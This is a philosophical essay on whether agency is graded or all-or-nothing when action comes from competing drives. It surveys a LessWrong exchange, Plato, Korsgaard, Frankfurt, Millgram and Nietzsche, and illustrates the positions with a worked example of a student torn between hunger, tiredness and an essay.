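# Is agency a matter of degree or all-or-nothing when action comes from competing drives?

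## The question and the terms it needs

Agency is the capacity to act for goals that are one's own. Most definitions start there but differ on what else an agent must have. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define the core of agency as the capacity to act upon the world, and upon or with other agents. A stone that rolls downhill has no agency, while a person who walks downhill to catch a bus has some, and a dog that runs down after a ball probably does too.

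According to many theories in philosophy and psychology, a person or an animal acts from several drives at once, such as hunger, fatigue, fear and ambition, which often favour different actions. On these theories, the whole creature counts as an agent when its drives work together. But drives can work together more or less well. Agency may therefore come in degrees too, or it may appear only once the drives work together well enough, or it may depend on something other than how well they work together.

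The disagreement appears in a short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. The exchange began under Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg's post *To what degree do you model people as agents?* (25 August 2013). She reported that she and her friends thought of some people as agents and of others as "complex systems". She compared this to the difference between player characters in a game, whom human players control, and non-player characters, which follow a script.

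One reader took the contrast to be between active and passive people, and saw these as the ends of an axis rather than two kinds. Most people were somewhere in the middle, and a person's place on the axis was a feature of her personality. Another reader, derefr, objected that a continuum makes agency look static. derefr preferred to picture a mind as a colony of basic agents, each striving for one simple thing, sometimes cooperating and sometimes overriding one another. Agency would then resemble magnetism, which a piece of iron shows as a whole when the tiny magnets inside it line up. On this view, agency arises when "enough of you" wants some outcome that no confusion remains about what to do instead, and one can then treat the colony as a single large agent with its own goals.

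The first reader replied that this describes internal conflict, not agency. On this reader's account, agency concerns the propensity to act, which does not depend only on how far a person's drives agree. Depressed people, for example, have very little agency, and this is hardly because they have a strong instinct to do nothing.

Neither side offered data, and the post was about how people think of one another, which may not match what those people are like. Another reader pressed this point, arguing that we readily explain conduct we approve of by a person's goals and conduct we dislike by causes acting on her, so a smoker seems less of an agent than a jogger. Still, the two comments and the reply contain three distinct ideas of what agency is, and we need a few definitions to distinguish them.

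### Six terms and one student

A student sits at her desk at eleven at night. Her essay is due at nine the next morning, she last ate at noon, and she slept badly the night before.

A *drive* is a lasting disposition to pursue one kind of goal. The student has at least three drives that matter tonight. Her drive to eat favours going to the kitchen, her drive to rest favours going to bed, and her drive to do well in her course favours writing.

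A *sub-agent* is a part of a system that someone describes as having and pursuing goals itself. If the student tells a friend that part of her was bargaining for an early night, she is describing a sub-agent. derefr used "drive" and "sub-agent" interchangeably, but a drive such as hunger can make food attractive without planning anything. A sub-agent already has some agency, so a theory that builds the student out of sub-agents explains her agency through theirs and must still explain whether theirs comes in degrees.

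*Agency* is the capacity to act for goals that are the system's own. If the student writes because the essay matters to her, the goal is hers. One dispute is whether getting food is equally her own goal when a craving leads her to the kitchen against her better judgement.

*Alignment* of drives is the extent to which a system's drives favour the same action at a given time. A system is in *internal conflict* when its drives favour actions that cannot all be taken. The student is in conflict because she cannot write, cook and sleep at once. *Propensity to act* is how readily a system starts and sustains action, regardless of how well its drives agree.

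Alignment and propensity to act can vary separately, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, each drive has a strength, and alignment is the strength behind the best-supported action divided by the total strength of all the drives. This is one of many possible measures, and a crude one. Starting anything also takes effort, so the student acts only if the strength behind some action exceeds 1.

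| Evening | Hunger | Tiredness | Essay | Strength behind the leading action | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone at the desk | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.44 |
| A flatmate brings food to the desk | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Every drive at a tenth of its strength | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Fed, rested and faintly interested | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

When the flatmate brings a sandwich, hunger and ambition both favour staying at the desk, and alignment rises from 4/9 to 7/9. Dividing every strength by ten leaves alignment unchanged, because it is a ratio, but no drive is then strong enough to make the student act. On the last evening only one drive is active, so alignment is perfect, yet she still does not start. She can also do a lot when alignment is low. On the first evening, she might write a paragraph, go to the fridge, lie down for ten minutes and come back.

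This is the first reader's objection in numbers, and derefr could answer it by counting the reluctance to start as a drive too, a pull towards staying put with a strength of 1. The last evening would then involve conflict, but it still wouldn't count as a failure. Staying put would have 1 of the 1.4 units of strength, an alignment of 0.71, so the student would look like a fairly unified agent whose aim is to sit still. That implies the powerful instinct to mope that the first reader found implausible. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether inertia counts as a drive.

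Philosophers differ on what goes wrong in depression. *Depression's Threat to Self-Governance* argues that a person with melancholic depression may fail to form the desire she most wants to act on, so the drive is missing. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* holds that depressed people's desires, like their moral judgements, sometimes fail to motivate them, which is closer to a drive that is present but too weak to produce action. Neither paper describes a conflict between strong drives, though only studies of patients can show how often either description fits.

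### Four questions inside the dispute

"Is agency a matter of degree?" sounds like one question. The exchange on the forum shows people answering at least four.

Part of the question concerns the concept of agency. Some words, such as "tall", apply by degrees with no natural cut-off, while others, such as "prime" for numbers, either apply or don't. Everyday talk about agency leans towards degrees. *The Power of Agency*, an earlier post on the forum, invites readers to imagine what they could do if they were "just a bit more agenty". LessWrong defines agency as the property of acting effectively to achieve one's goals, and adds that the more agency a being has, the better one can predict its actions from those goals. The definition also mentions a rock, which has no goals and cannot act, so the scale has a zero. A concept can therefore allow degrees among agents while drawing a sharp line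 between agents and everything else. But usage settles little, since people also say "very pregnant" although pregnancy is all-or-nothing.

How agency changes as alignment rises is separate from the question about the word. We can distinguish three shapes this change might take, and illustrate them with the student's evening if we score agency from 0 to 1.

- It may rise smoothly, every gain in agreement bringing a little more agency. In the simplest version agency equals alignment, so the sandwich takes the student from 0.44 to 0.78.
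- It may stay at zero up to a *threshold*, a value at which the system's behaviour changes in kind, and climb gradually from there. With a threshold of 0.5 and a straight line above it, the student goes from 0 to 0.56.
- It may jump. With the same threshold she goes from 0 to 1, and further agreement adds nothing.

derefr's phrase "enough of you" suggests a threshold, but it is silent on what happens above it. It fits a jump and it fits a gradual climb. The comparison with magnets does not decide the matter by itself either, since magnets differ in strength.

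Whether a change is sudden or gradual does not settle whether the property involved is a matter of degree or all-or-nothing. Brightness is a matter of degree, though a light switch changes it suddenly, and legal adulthood is all-or-nothing, though it depends on age, which increases gradually. Someone could therefore find a sudden jump in behaviour when drives align and still hold that agency comes in degrees on either side of it. It would also be consistent to find a smooth curve and hold that a creature becomes an agent at one point along it, but anyone who held this would have to explain why it happens at that point and no other.

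Much of the disagreement is over which quantity people are grading. derefr was grading agreement, and the first reader was grading readiness to act. Dixon-Luinenburg's post listed three other quantities: how far one can rely on a person to take responsibility for a problem, how surprising and impressive their ideas are, and how well the pattern "they wanted X, so they took action Y and got what they wanted" describes what they do. Another reader proposed "surplus executive function", meaning the planning ability, willpower and energy a person has left after meeting their regular demands.

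A person can be high on one of these scales and low on another. A student with two jobs and a sick parent may finish every essay but have nothing left for anything else, so she is high on readiness to act and low on surplus. A child whom adults allow no freedom to act as she chooses lacks agency on LessWrong's definition, however well her drives agree, because the limits come from outside her. The student who is fed, rested and idle has perfectly aligned drives, yet her one goal, the essay, is a poor guide to what she will do next. Two people who rank the agency of these three people differently may not disagree about any of them, and may only be using the same word for different scales.

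It also matters whether agency belongs to a person, a stretch of time, or a single act. The first reader treated it as a trait that a person keeps from year to year. derefr's complaint that a continuum sounds static makes most sense as an objection to that view. The objection would be that drives align and conflict again within an afternoon, so agency should belong to a stretch of time. Another of derefr's comments in the same thread supports this reading. There, derefr writes that most people lose 10 "agency points" around their computers and advises them to try being an agent for a minute. Being an agent for a minute sounds like a state one enters and leaves, but points are a matter of degree, so derefr shouldn't be classed simply as believing that agency is all-or-nothing. Many philosophers have taken the single act to be the basic bearer of agency.

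Once we distinguish the bearers of agency, such as acts, evenings and persons, agency can be both graded and all-or-nothing in the same case. Suppose that each thing the student does either is her own act or is not, with nothing in between. Writing the opening paragraph is her own act, but reaching for her phone half-asleep is not. Over the evening, 14 of the 20 things she does are her own acts, and over the term the share is nine in ten. Agency is then all-or-nothing for acts and a matter of degree for evenings and persons. The two readers could both be right, one about the student's character and the other about her evening, but they would still disagree about depression, because that disagreement is about the quantity.

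### Three positions

The *graded view* holds that a system can have more or less agency, with no special point at which agency begins. Applied to drives, it implies that the student is more of an agent when the sandwich arrives, and it would place infants, animals and exhausted adults at various points on the same scale. The view is attractive because the features usually thought to make up agency, such as planning, persistence and agreement among drives, all seem to vary by degree. It is harder to reconcile with practices that look binary, such as a tutor asking whether the student really meant to submit a blank file and wanting a yes or a no.

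According to the *all-or-nothing view*, a system either is an agent or is not. A defender can accept that the student may be more or less conflicted and more or less effective, but deny that these differences make her more or less of an agent. Similarly, a committee either has a quorum or lacks one, and extra members may improve the meeting without making it more quorate. A defender must explain why there is a line between agents and non-agents, and why it falls where it does. Drawing the line at full agreement among drives has the awkward result that hardly anyone would ever count as an agent, since hardly anyone is ever free of conflict.

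On the remaining view, agreement between drives and agency are separate quantities, and one can change without the other. The first reader held this view, which leaves open whether agency itself comes in degrees. Two kinds of case support it. The depressed person has little conflict of the relevant kind but also acts little, while someone else can be in conflict and still have agency that seems perfectly sound. In *Learning to exercise agency*, drmaciver gives the example of a noisy hot water system. The noise is annoying, but finding a good plumber is expensive and a lot of work, so leaving it alone may be a reasonable trade-off between competing preferences and not a failure of agency. Similarly, the student might weigh the late penalty against a night's sleep, decide that the sleep is worth more, and go to bed hungry with the essay unwritten, even though her drives disagree as much as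 they did at eleven o'clock.

A defender of the alignment theory can reply that her drives became organised when she decided, in a way that lets one of them be overridden while the outcome remains hers, even if her hunger did not align with the rest. This is usually called *unity*, the property of a system whose parts are organised so that its acts can be ascribed to the whole. Unity in this sense can survive a great deal of conflict, and whether it comes in degrees is a separate question from whether agreement does.

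## Philosophical arguments that acting requires a unified self

The idea that a person must be unified to act goes back to Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC. In it, Thrasymachus argues that injustice benefits the unjust, most of all on a large scale. Pickpockets get punished, while a tyrant who robs a whole city becomes rich and envied. Socrates, the main speaker, replies that a gang of thieves who cheat each other will never manage a robbery, so even an unjust plan needs some justice among the people who carry it out. He then argues that injustice within one person would set him against himself, so a completely unjust person could achieve nothing.

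The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard built a theory of action on this argument. In *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant* (2022), the Spanish translation of a 1999 essay, she admits that the argument looks false, since we seem to see unjust people getting things done all the time. Her defence of Socrates depends on what Plato later says about the soul.

### Plato's divided soul

Plato argues from internal conflict that the soul has parts. Nothing can want and reject the same object at the same time with the same part of itself. If a thirsty man refuses to drink because he judges that the drink would harm him, his refusal must come from a different part of him than his thirst. Plato calls the part that thirsts appetite and the part that calculates reason. He adds a third part, spirit, which feels anger and indignation. His example is Leontius, who wanted to look at some corpses,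 was disgusted with himself for wanting to, and scolded his own eyes. Leontius's anger opposed an appetite, so it was not an appetite itself. It was not reason either, since small children and animals get angry without being able to reason.

Plato compares reason to a city's rulers, spirit to the soldiers who enforce the rulers' decisions, and appetite to the farmers and traders who supply what the city needs. A city is just when each class does its own work and doesn't interfere with the others, and a soul is just when its parts do the same. Plato also wants the classes to agree, but only about who should rule, so a person's drives need not all favour the same action. The thirsty man who turns down the drink is still thirsty, but his soul is in order as long as his thirst does not override his judgement.

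Order can also be missing when the drives agree. Korsgaard points to a passage in Plato about a person who is thirsty and has no reason not to drink. Plato says that even this person assents to his thirst before he drinks, as if answering a question. When the sandwich brings the student's drives into line, Plato would still want to know whether she decided to stay at her desk. It would not be enough for him that her drives happened to line up, as in derefr's comparison with magnets.

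In Plato's account of the soul, reason gives orders and spirit obeys them. This makes the parts agents themselves, so Plato also has to explain what unifies each part. Korsgaard reduces this problem by treating the parts as stages of a deliberate action. A person feels a desire to do something, decides whether to do it, and then carries out the decision despite pleasure, pain or fear.

Books VIII and IX of the *Republic* describe how the order decays through five kinds of city, from best to worst, each matched with a kind of man. In an aristocracy, or rule by the best, reason rules for the good of the whole. The timocratic man lets spirit rule and lives for honour. The oligarchic man lives for money and uses reason only to work out how to get more of it. He holds down his other appetites for fear of losing his fortune, and Plato thinks he is really two men. The democratic man treats all his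 desires as equals, so he drinks one day and diets the next, takes up exercise and drops it, and dabbles in philosophy. In the tyrannical man, one lawless passion has taken over everything else.

A ranking like this suggests that unity comes in degrees, though Plato's standard isn't obvious. He puts the tyrannical man last, even though most of the man's strength is behind one goal, because his ruling passion does nothing for the rest of him. Plato adds that such a soul, taken as a whole, is the least able to do what it wants. So the ranking measures how far the ruling part serves the whole, not how firmly it rules. Plato also assumes that reason is the natural ruler, an assumption that Friedrich Nietzsche dropped when he pictured the self as an order among drives.

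### Korsgaard's argument from action to unity

Korsgaard argues against what she calls the combat model, in which reason and passion are two forces that fight over what a person does. David Hume had already attacked this model because he thought reason is not a force. Korsgaard objects that it leaves out the person. If the stronger force simply produces what someone does, her actions hardly differ from her blushes and twitches. Adding that she chooses between reason and passion doesn't help, because we would then need to know who she is, apart from both, and on what basis she could choose. She couldn't choose by weighing the merits of each, since that would already be siding with reason.

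A political constitution suggests a better model. When a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war with Athens only if the attacker is a soldier following the orders of Sparta's rulers, because its constitution leaves that decision to them. Similarly, a person acts only when what she does comes from her own constitution, meaning the way her parts work together to make decisions and carry them out. Korsgaard (2008) writes in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* that an action "issues from the person's constitution and therefore from the person as a whole".

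This also explains why reason should win when it conflicts with passion. A person follows reason because her constitution gives reason the authority to decide, and she identifies with the whole constitution rather than with reason alone. Plato is not consistent on this point. Late in the *Republic* he compares appetite to a beast with many heads, spirit to a lion and reason to a human being, which suggests that a man really is his reason. Korsgaard accepts that the text supports both readings.

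Her book *Self-Constitution* (2009) turns the model into an argument about morality. We can set it out in six steps.

1. An action is something a person does, as opposed to something that happens in her or to her.
2. We must therefore be able to attribute an action to the whole person, and not just to one of her desires.
3. A collection of desires is not yet a whole person. To be the cause of what she does, she must choose between her desires on a principle that she regards as her own.
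4. To choose on a principle is to will it as a universal law, that is, as holding in every relevantly similar case. This is Korsgaard's version of the categorical imperative, the basic principle in the ethics of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant.
5. Some principles unify a person better than others. The moral law, which allows only principles that all rational beings could act on together, unifies her best.
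6. Anyone who acts is therefore trying to meet the standard set by the moral law, whether or not she knows it, and wrongdoing is a way of failing at action itself.

"Self-constitution" refers to what happens at the third step. Korsgaard holds that people make themselves into agents by choosing, so no finished self exists before they act.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth step, which Korsgaard defends by arguing against what she calls particularistic willing. Suppose the student goes to the kitchen because she is hungry, but thinks this has no bearing on any other occasion, even an identical evening next week. A minute later she acts on her tiredness in the same way. Nothing then distinguishes her from the impulses that happen to be moving her, and she would be, in Korsgaard's words, "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".

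In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a long review of the book, Garnett (2011) finds a gap here. A person may identify with a desire about her desires, such as a desire that her ambition should win tonight. She then takes that desire to represent where she stands, so she is not merely watching her desires compete, even though she has adopted no principle about other nights. Korsgaard might answer that the student could step back from this higher-order desire and see it as one more force acting on her. But she could step back from a principle in the same way, and in practice people stop reflecting at some point and act. The objection seems right. If a commitment for one evening can make an act one's own, agency is easier to achieve, because it doesn't require a policy for other evenings.

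### The problem of bad action

Taken strictly, the argument proves too much, because if only a unified person can act and wrongdoing comes from disunity, then a wrongdoer has not acted. When factions fight a civil war, the city itself is not acting. Similarly, if greed caused a man to steal, the theft would not be something he did, and blaming him for it would make no more sense than blaming him for a twitch. Korsgaard points out that Kant has the same difficulty, because he identifies free action with action that conforms to the categorical imperative, so bad action seems to be something that our desires cause in us.

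Korsgaard's solution is to compare an action to a house. A house is a shelter that people can live in. Someone who builds one with a leaking roof has still built a house, and was doing the same thing as a good builder, but did it badly. Korsgaard calls a thing "defective" when it falls short of the standards of its own kind. A bad action is defective because it does a poor job of unifying the person who performs it. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, quotes her as holding that unifying oneself "admits of degrees".

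Treating unity as a matter of degree may weaken the original requirement. Suppose we scored a person's unity from 0 to 1. Requiring a score of 1 would rule out nearly everyone, just as requiring full agreement among drives would. Accepting any score above 0 would exclude almost nobody, since even a man controlled by his impulses has some organisation. Korsgaard's view is close to this lenient version. On Garnett's reading, she thinks behaviour fails to be action only when it fails the standards altogether, as a pile of bricks fails to be a house. But then the student already meets the requirement at 0.3, and it gives her no reason to aim for 0.9.

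Korsgaard would answer that nobody can try to build a house without trying to build a good one, because the idea of a shelter guides every step of the work. This is true of a builder who wants a shelter, but it seems less true of a landlord who wants the cheapest structure that legally counts as a house. He aims to meet the minimum and no more, and he can do exactly that. If acting is also like building a house in this respect, a person can aim to be just unified enough to get what she wants.

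Garnett traces the problem to two meanings of unity. In one sense, a group is unified if it has a constitution at all, so that somebody can speak for it. Canada's foreign minister can demand on Canada's behalf that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, while a Canadian pundit can make that demand only personally. Having a constitution does not seem to be a matter of degree. The quality of a constitution clearly is a matter of degree, and Korsgaard measures it by how well the constitution unifies. Yet her argument that a mere heap of impulses cannot act shows only that agents need some constitution. Garnett adds that a thing may need one kind of unity and do very well without another. Republics, for example, deliberately separate their powers without making their constitutions defective.

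Korsgaard illustrates the democratic soul with Jeremy, a college student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless, goes for a walk, and sees an interesting book in a shop window. On his way into the shop he meets his friend Neil and goes to a bar with him for a beer instead. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, in too much pain to study. Each impulse undoes the one before it, and Korsgaard concludes that Jeremy is almost incapable of effective action.

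But Garnett points out that Jeremy follows a principle all evening, which is to act on whatever desire is strongest at the moment, so he is not a heap of impulses. Jeremy does lack commitment to any larger aim, but the tyrannical man has more of that commitment than anyone, and Korsgaard thinks he is even less unified than Jeremy. Garnett also changes the story so that a just person has the same evening. Suppose the book is a rare edition that Jeremy has long wanted to give his father, and Neil is someone he hopes to win over. Jeremy now has a good reason for every change of plan, but he still comes home with a headache and nothing done. Getting nothing done is therefore poor evidence that a person is badly unified.

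Pauer-Studer observes that people who do evil often plan it carefully, and may act as a whole in the sense Korsgaard's theory requires. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, similarly argues that the theory cannot account for evil. Korsgaard replies, drawing on Plato's bad constitutions, that such a person does govern himself by a law, but the wrong one, such as honour or a single obsession. Pauer-Studer objects that this reply undermines Korsgaard's case for morality, which depends on the claim that an agent who governs himself must already follow the categorical imperative.

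Treating agency as a matter of degree also creates a problem about blame. If worse actions are less fully a person's own, then the worst wrongdoers deserve the least blame, which can't be right. Korsgaard could avoid this result by separating whether an action is a person's own from how good it is. A man who builds a house with a leaking roof is still entirely its builder. But authorship would then be all-or-nothing, and only the quality of the action would come in degrees.

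Pauer-Studer draws a similar distinction using chess. A player who moves a pawn crosswise once has made a mistake within the game. If he keeps doing it, his opponent may conclude that he has stopped playing chess. Nobody can say at exactly which move he stopped, although some cases are clear. Pauer-Studer applies this to morality, not to action in general, so a persistent wrongdoer may lose his standing as a moral agent but can still act.

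The most defensible version of the requirement seems to be that an agent needs a minimum of organisation, low enough for Jeremy and the tyrannical man to meet. Unity can vary widely above that minimum, but Korsgaard's argument gives no reason to think that a more unified person is more the author of her actions.

### Frankfurt on wantons and wholehearted people

Another American philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, instead distinguished between wanting something and wanting to be moved by that want. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he described two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he did not want to act on. The other may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him. Frankfurt called him a wanton, and held that a creature is a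 person only if it cares which of its desires moves it.

Frankfurt holds that wantons, creatures that do not care which of their desires they act on, can still act. They include animals and small children. *The Problem of Action* (1978) compares a spider that walks across the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings. The first spider is doing something, even though it is a wanton. The unwilling addict is a person despite his divided will. So Frankfurt makes personhood depend on a person's attitude to her own desires, but he does not make action depend on unity. Korsgaard could reply that her requirement applies to creatures that can step back from their desires, and that instinct already organises a spider's behaviour.

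Whether someone is a wanton with respect to a single desire seems to be a yes-or-no matter, because she either takes a side on it or doesn't. The student who reaches for her phone half-asleep is a wanton for that moment. Over a life, wantonness comes in degrees, and Frankfurt allowed that adults can be more or less wanton, depending on how often they act on desires without having taken a side on them.

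*Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) describes a problem with taking a side. If a desire is really mine because I have a second desire in its favour, we can ask what makes the second desire mine. A third desire would raise the same question. If I stop the series by simply deciding that one of them is mine, I seem to be standing outside all my desires, and the theory has explained nothing about me.

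Frankfurt's later answer was wholeheartedness. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he argued that the series stops, without any further attitude, when a person is satisfied with where she stands, meaning that she has no inclination to change it. A wholehearted person may still have strong opposing desires, provided that she herself is on only one side. Someone who is on both sides is ambivalent, which Frankfurt regarded as a kind of illness of the will.

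Wholeheartedness comes in degrees, as fullness does. A glass is either full or not, but one that is not full can be nearly full or almost empty. Similarly, one person has a slight doubt about her marriage and another is evenly torn. Complete wholeheartedness is the top of that scale. The wanton is not at the bottom, because he has no stake in the outcome and is not torn at all. The scale therefore measures ambivalence in people who have already taken some side.

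In one of Frankfurt's examples, a person acts wholeheartedly against her own reasoning. A mother concludes that she ought to give up her child for adoption and never revises this judgement. But when it is time to sign the papers, she keeps the child, "because she simply cannot bring herself to give her child away". Garnett uses the case against Korsgaard, because the mother follows no principle but her decision deeply expresses who she is. Plato would have to call her soul disordered, because what moved her went against her own calculation. It is much harder to believe that she did not act, or that her love was merely a force working inside her.

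### Millgram's objection that unity is overrated

Plato, Korsgaard and Frankfurt disagree about what unity is but all consider its absence a defect, whereas the philosopher Elijah Millgram does not. His main target in *Segmented Agency* is Michael Bratman's theory that policies unify a person. For instance, the student might adopt a policy of giving tiredness no weight in the week before a deadline. In Bratman's view, because such policies are stable and determine which desires count as reasons, they unify a person's life over time and represent where she stands when her desires conflict.

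Millgram thinks that human beings live differently, specialising in one thing and then in another. A researcher explores a subject tentatively, while a middle manager works out how to move a set of figures. When a researcher becomes a dean, she needs new standards and even a new way of making decisions, and her old policies about what counts as a reason would make her bad at the job. Millgram calls such lives segmented. A fragmented person lacks unity at a single time, whereas a segmented person is unified during each stretch of her life, but not in the same way throughout. He adds that some people are fundamentally wrong about what matters, and that the usual view does not let them face up to this by deciding to change. This is because the view identifies a person with the policies she would need to reject.

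Millgram's later paper *Bounded Agency* (2019) goes further and rejects measuring real agents against an ideal one. For him, the central feature of agency is the ability to stay on track. A gust of wind may blow a ball off target when it is kicked across a car park, but a person walking across will correct for the wind and go round the children in her way. She also copes with good reasons to give up, such as a colleague who needs her help on her day off.

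A trait that helps a person pursue her goals in one environment can hinder her in another. An incorruptible official does well in an honest institution, but gets nothing done where every decision depends on trading favours. Wartime conscription interrupts the plans of healthy people, while those too sick to serve can continue with theirs. Ways of organising a mind also suit some environments better than others. Someone who lives by plans will do badly in a failed state, where planning is futile. Someone who does more of whatever feels good can adapt when his old goals stop mattering, but he can also become addicted to heroin.

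An ideal agent might change its organisation whenever its surroundings changed. Millgram compares such an agent to Zelig, the hero of a Woody Allen film, who fits in wherever he goes. In a hostile society Zelig would fit in out of fear, and in an early kibbutz out of enthusiasm for an ideal. It is unclear whether he would have the same stake in fitting in each time, and so whether he has kept to a single aim.

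If Millgram is right, agency can be a matter of degree without having a single scale. Suppose that a student who plans finishes nine of her ten projects in a calm term, but only two of ten in a term when her employer keeps changing her shifts. A student who improvises finishes six in a calm term and five in a chaotic one. The planner stays on track better in calm terms and the improviser in chaotic ones. Each finishes eleven in total, so we can rank one above the other only by deciding that one kind of term matters more.

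Millgram's examples are sketches, though, and many of them show only that a flexible person can succeed where a rigid one fails, which is weaker than the claim he needs. An official who trades favours may be single-minded about what he wants to achieve, and his soul may be better ordered than that of an honest colleague who agonises over every request.

Defenders of unity reply best when they concede that people change over the years and focus on the moment of action. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues that even at a single moment, a person's reasons to think of herself as one are practical rather than metaphysical, because she has one body and has to settle what to do with it. A dean with two sets of standards cannot both approve a budget and reject it, so in the budget meeting she must decide by one set or the other. Millgram seems to accept this, because in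 contrasting segmented with fragmented lives he allows that a person needs some order within each segment.

Korsgaard also wants unity over time, but her case for this is weaker. She discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals, who expects to grow conservative before he inherits his family's land. He signs a contract, revocable only by his wife, to give the land to the peasants, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself and therefore fails as an agent. Garnett replies that even a very virtuous woman might have good evidence that her character will decline. She could then have a duty to limit the damage in advance, and it would be strange to call this a failure of agency.

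The argument from one body therefore supports unity only for as long as an action lasts, which is roughly the minimum that remained after the problem of bad action, and it may not support even that. Members of a committee with a single microphone have to speak one at a time, but this does not give them a collective position. For that they need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns their separate preferences into one choice, and the rule must meet formal conditions before its results look like the choices of one agent.

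## Nietzsche's account of the self as an order among drives

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche describes the soul as a social structure of drives and emotions. If a person is only her drives, her agency must consist in how they are arranged. Nietzsche also thought the right arrangement was uncommon. He wrote in a notebook that "nothing is rarer than a personal action", because most of what people do expresses their class, their surroundings or an accident.

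### What a drive is

Nietzsche's remarks about drives are scattered over many books, so scholars have had to reconstruct what he meant. Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, argues that a drive is a disposition that gives a person an evaluative orientation. Because of the drive, she notices some things and overlooks others, has feelings about what she notices, and sees certain actions as called for.

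A drive differs from an ordinary desire in what satisfies it. A desire for a glass of water ends when the person drinks. A drive has an aim, which is a kind of activity, and an object, which is whatever the person happens to direct that activity at. Katsafanas takes this distinction from Sigmund Freud. The aim of the aggressive drive is aggressive behaviour, and its object could be a rival, another driver or a cashier. Defeating the rival doesn't end the drive, which will return with another object.

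Drives can also become active without any outside cause, as hunger can when there is no food in sight. Someone whose aggressive drive is active, but who has nobody to be angry with, will tend to find somebody. For example, he might take a cashier's distraction as a snub and make a rude remark. In Nietzsche's own example, a stranger in the marketplace laughs at us as we walk past. One person hardly notices, another is furious, and a third starts wondering what laughter is. They react differently to the same laugh because different drives are active in them.

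Nietzsche often wrote about drives as if they were people. He said that they interpret the world and that each wants to master the others. Some scholars, such as Peter Poellner, take this literally, which turns drives into sub-agents and leaves their own agency unexplained. Others treat a drive as any settled tendency, but a tendency to forget one's keys doesn't interpret anything. Katsafanas proposes that a drive cannot interpret or evaluate on its own, but that a whole person can, and that her drives affect how she does so.

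### How a drive can steer a free decision

Katsafanas adapts a story by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch to show how this works when someone is trying to be fair. A mother dislikes her daughter-in-law, whom she finds vulgar, brusque and childish. In Murdoch's version, the mother eventually suspects that she is jealous, makes herself look again, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as simple, spontaneous and youthful.

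Katsafanas imagines the mother-in-law at an earlier stage, before she suspects anything. She asks herself whether she has good reason for her dislike, remembers her daughter-in-law's behaviour as vulgar, and concludes that the dislike is justified. Suppose she then decides to keep her distance. She believes that she has decided freely, since she examined her feelings before acting on them. But her daughter-in-law's manners looked vulgar to her partly because she was jealous, so the evidence she used to judge her dislike came partly from her jealousy.

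Katsafanas finds in John Locke and Kant the view that a person who reflects on a motive suspends its influence and can then decide on the merits. In *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will* (2012), Katsafanas argues that Nietzsche rejected this view but agreed with Kant that our motives do not determine our choices and that our choices cause our actions. The mother's decision does cause her to keep her distance, but she has no control over how the facts look to her while she is deciding. This is a difficulty for Korsgaard too, because on her account agents make their actions their own by stepping back from their desires and choosing between them.

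Katsafanas concludes that "choice may control action, but agents do not control choice". That seems too strong, because in Murdoch's original story the mother does correct her view by reflecting on it. Nietzsche would probably say that another drive, such as a wish to be fair, prompted her to look again. Even so, her reflection changed what she saw, and presumably what she went on to do. The example shows that a drive can steer a careful decision, but we can't learn from an invented case how often this happens.

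### Rule by a dominant drive

If reflection cannot free a person from her drives, her agency has to come from some order among them. On the most common reading, one drive or group of drives comes to dominate and orders the rest. Nietzsche wrote that the composer Richard Wagner began to develop as an artist when his ruling passion took charge of his nature. He called the opposite condition decadence, in which no drive rules and the disorder exhausts the person.

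This reading makes agency a matter of degree, because a hierarchy can be firm or loose and there is no obvious point at which a loose one stops being a hierarchy. The reading also fits Nietzsche's remark that free and unfree wills are both myths, and that "in real life it is only a matter of strong and weak wills".

But a strong will must be more than a strong desire. Katsafanas points out that a bird will leave a tasty morsel alone if it sees a cat nearby, because its fear is stronger than its hunger. If having one motive outweigh another were enough for a strong will, every animal with desires would have one, whereas Nietzsche thought only some people do. He described strength of will as the power not to react at once to a stimulus, and as the ability to keep a promise when circumstances change.

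Katsafanas raises a more serious objection in *Nietzsche's Account of Self-Conscious Agency* (2016). When an alcoholic's craving overrides all his other motives, one drive dominates completely, yet nobody would treat his drinking as a model of agency. Nietzsche mocked people who become the victim of some detail of themselves. Katsafanas thinks Nietzsche saw Wagner this way, as a man who was controlled by one drive but still lacked unity.

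A defender of the dominance reading could reply that the craving only pushes the other drives aside, while a true ruling drive uses them, as a composer's ambition can use his vanity and love of company. But this distinction doesn't exclude a resourceful alcoholic, who uses his charm and intelligence to get drink. To exclude him, the defender would have to require that the ruling drive also benefit the others. That requirement is close to Plato's standard, and it no longer measures agency by how firmly one drive rules.

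### Approval that survives self-knowledge

Katsafanas defines unity by how a person would respond to learning what moved her to act. An act she approves of shows unity if "further knowledge of the drives and affects" behind it would not undermine her approval, and disunity if it would. He holds that people perform genuine actions when they have this unity and otherwise merely behave.

The mother's coldness fails the test if she would be ashamed to learn that it came from jealousy. A Christian's charity also fails if he believes he is acting from compassion but is really enjoying his power over others, and would disown that motive. A person can pass while knowing very little about her drives, and without having deliberated before acting, as long as learning the truth would not change her mind.

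Unity in this sense differs from alignment. Suppose the student stays at her desk with her sandwich, but would be dismayed to learn that she is writing mainly to outdo her flatmate. Her act is then disunified, even though her drives are highly aligned. If she goes to bed instead and approves of doing so, knowing how strongly her ambition opposes it, her act is unified despite the conflict.

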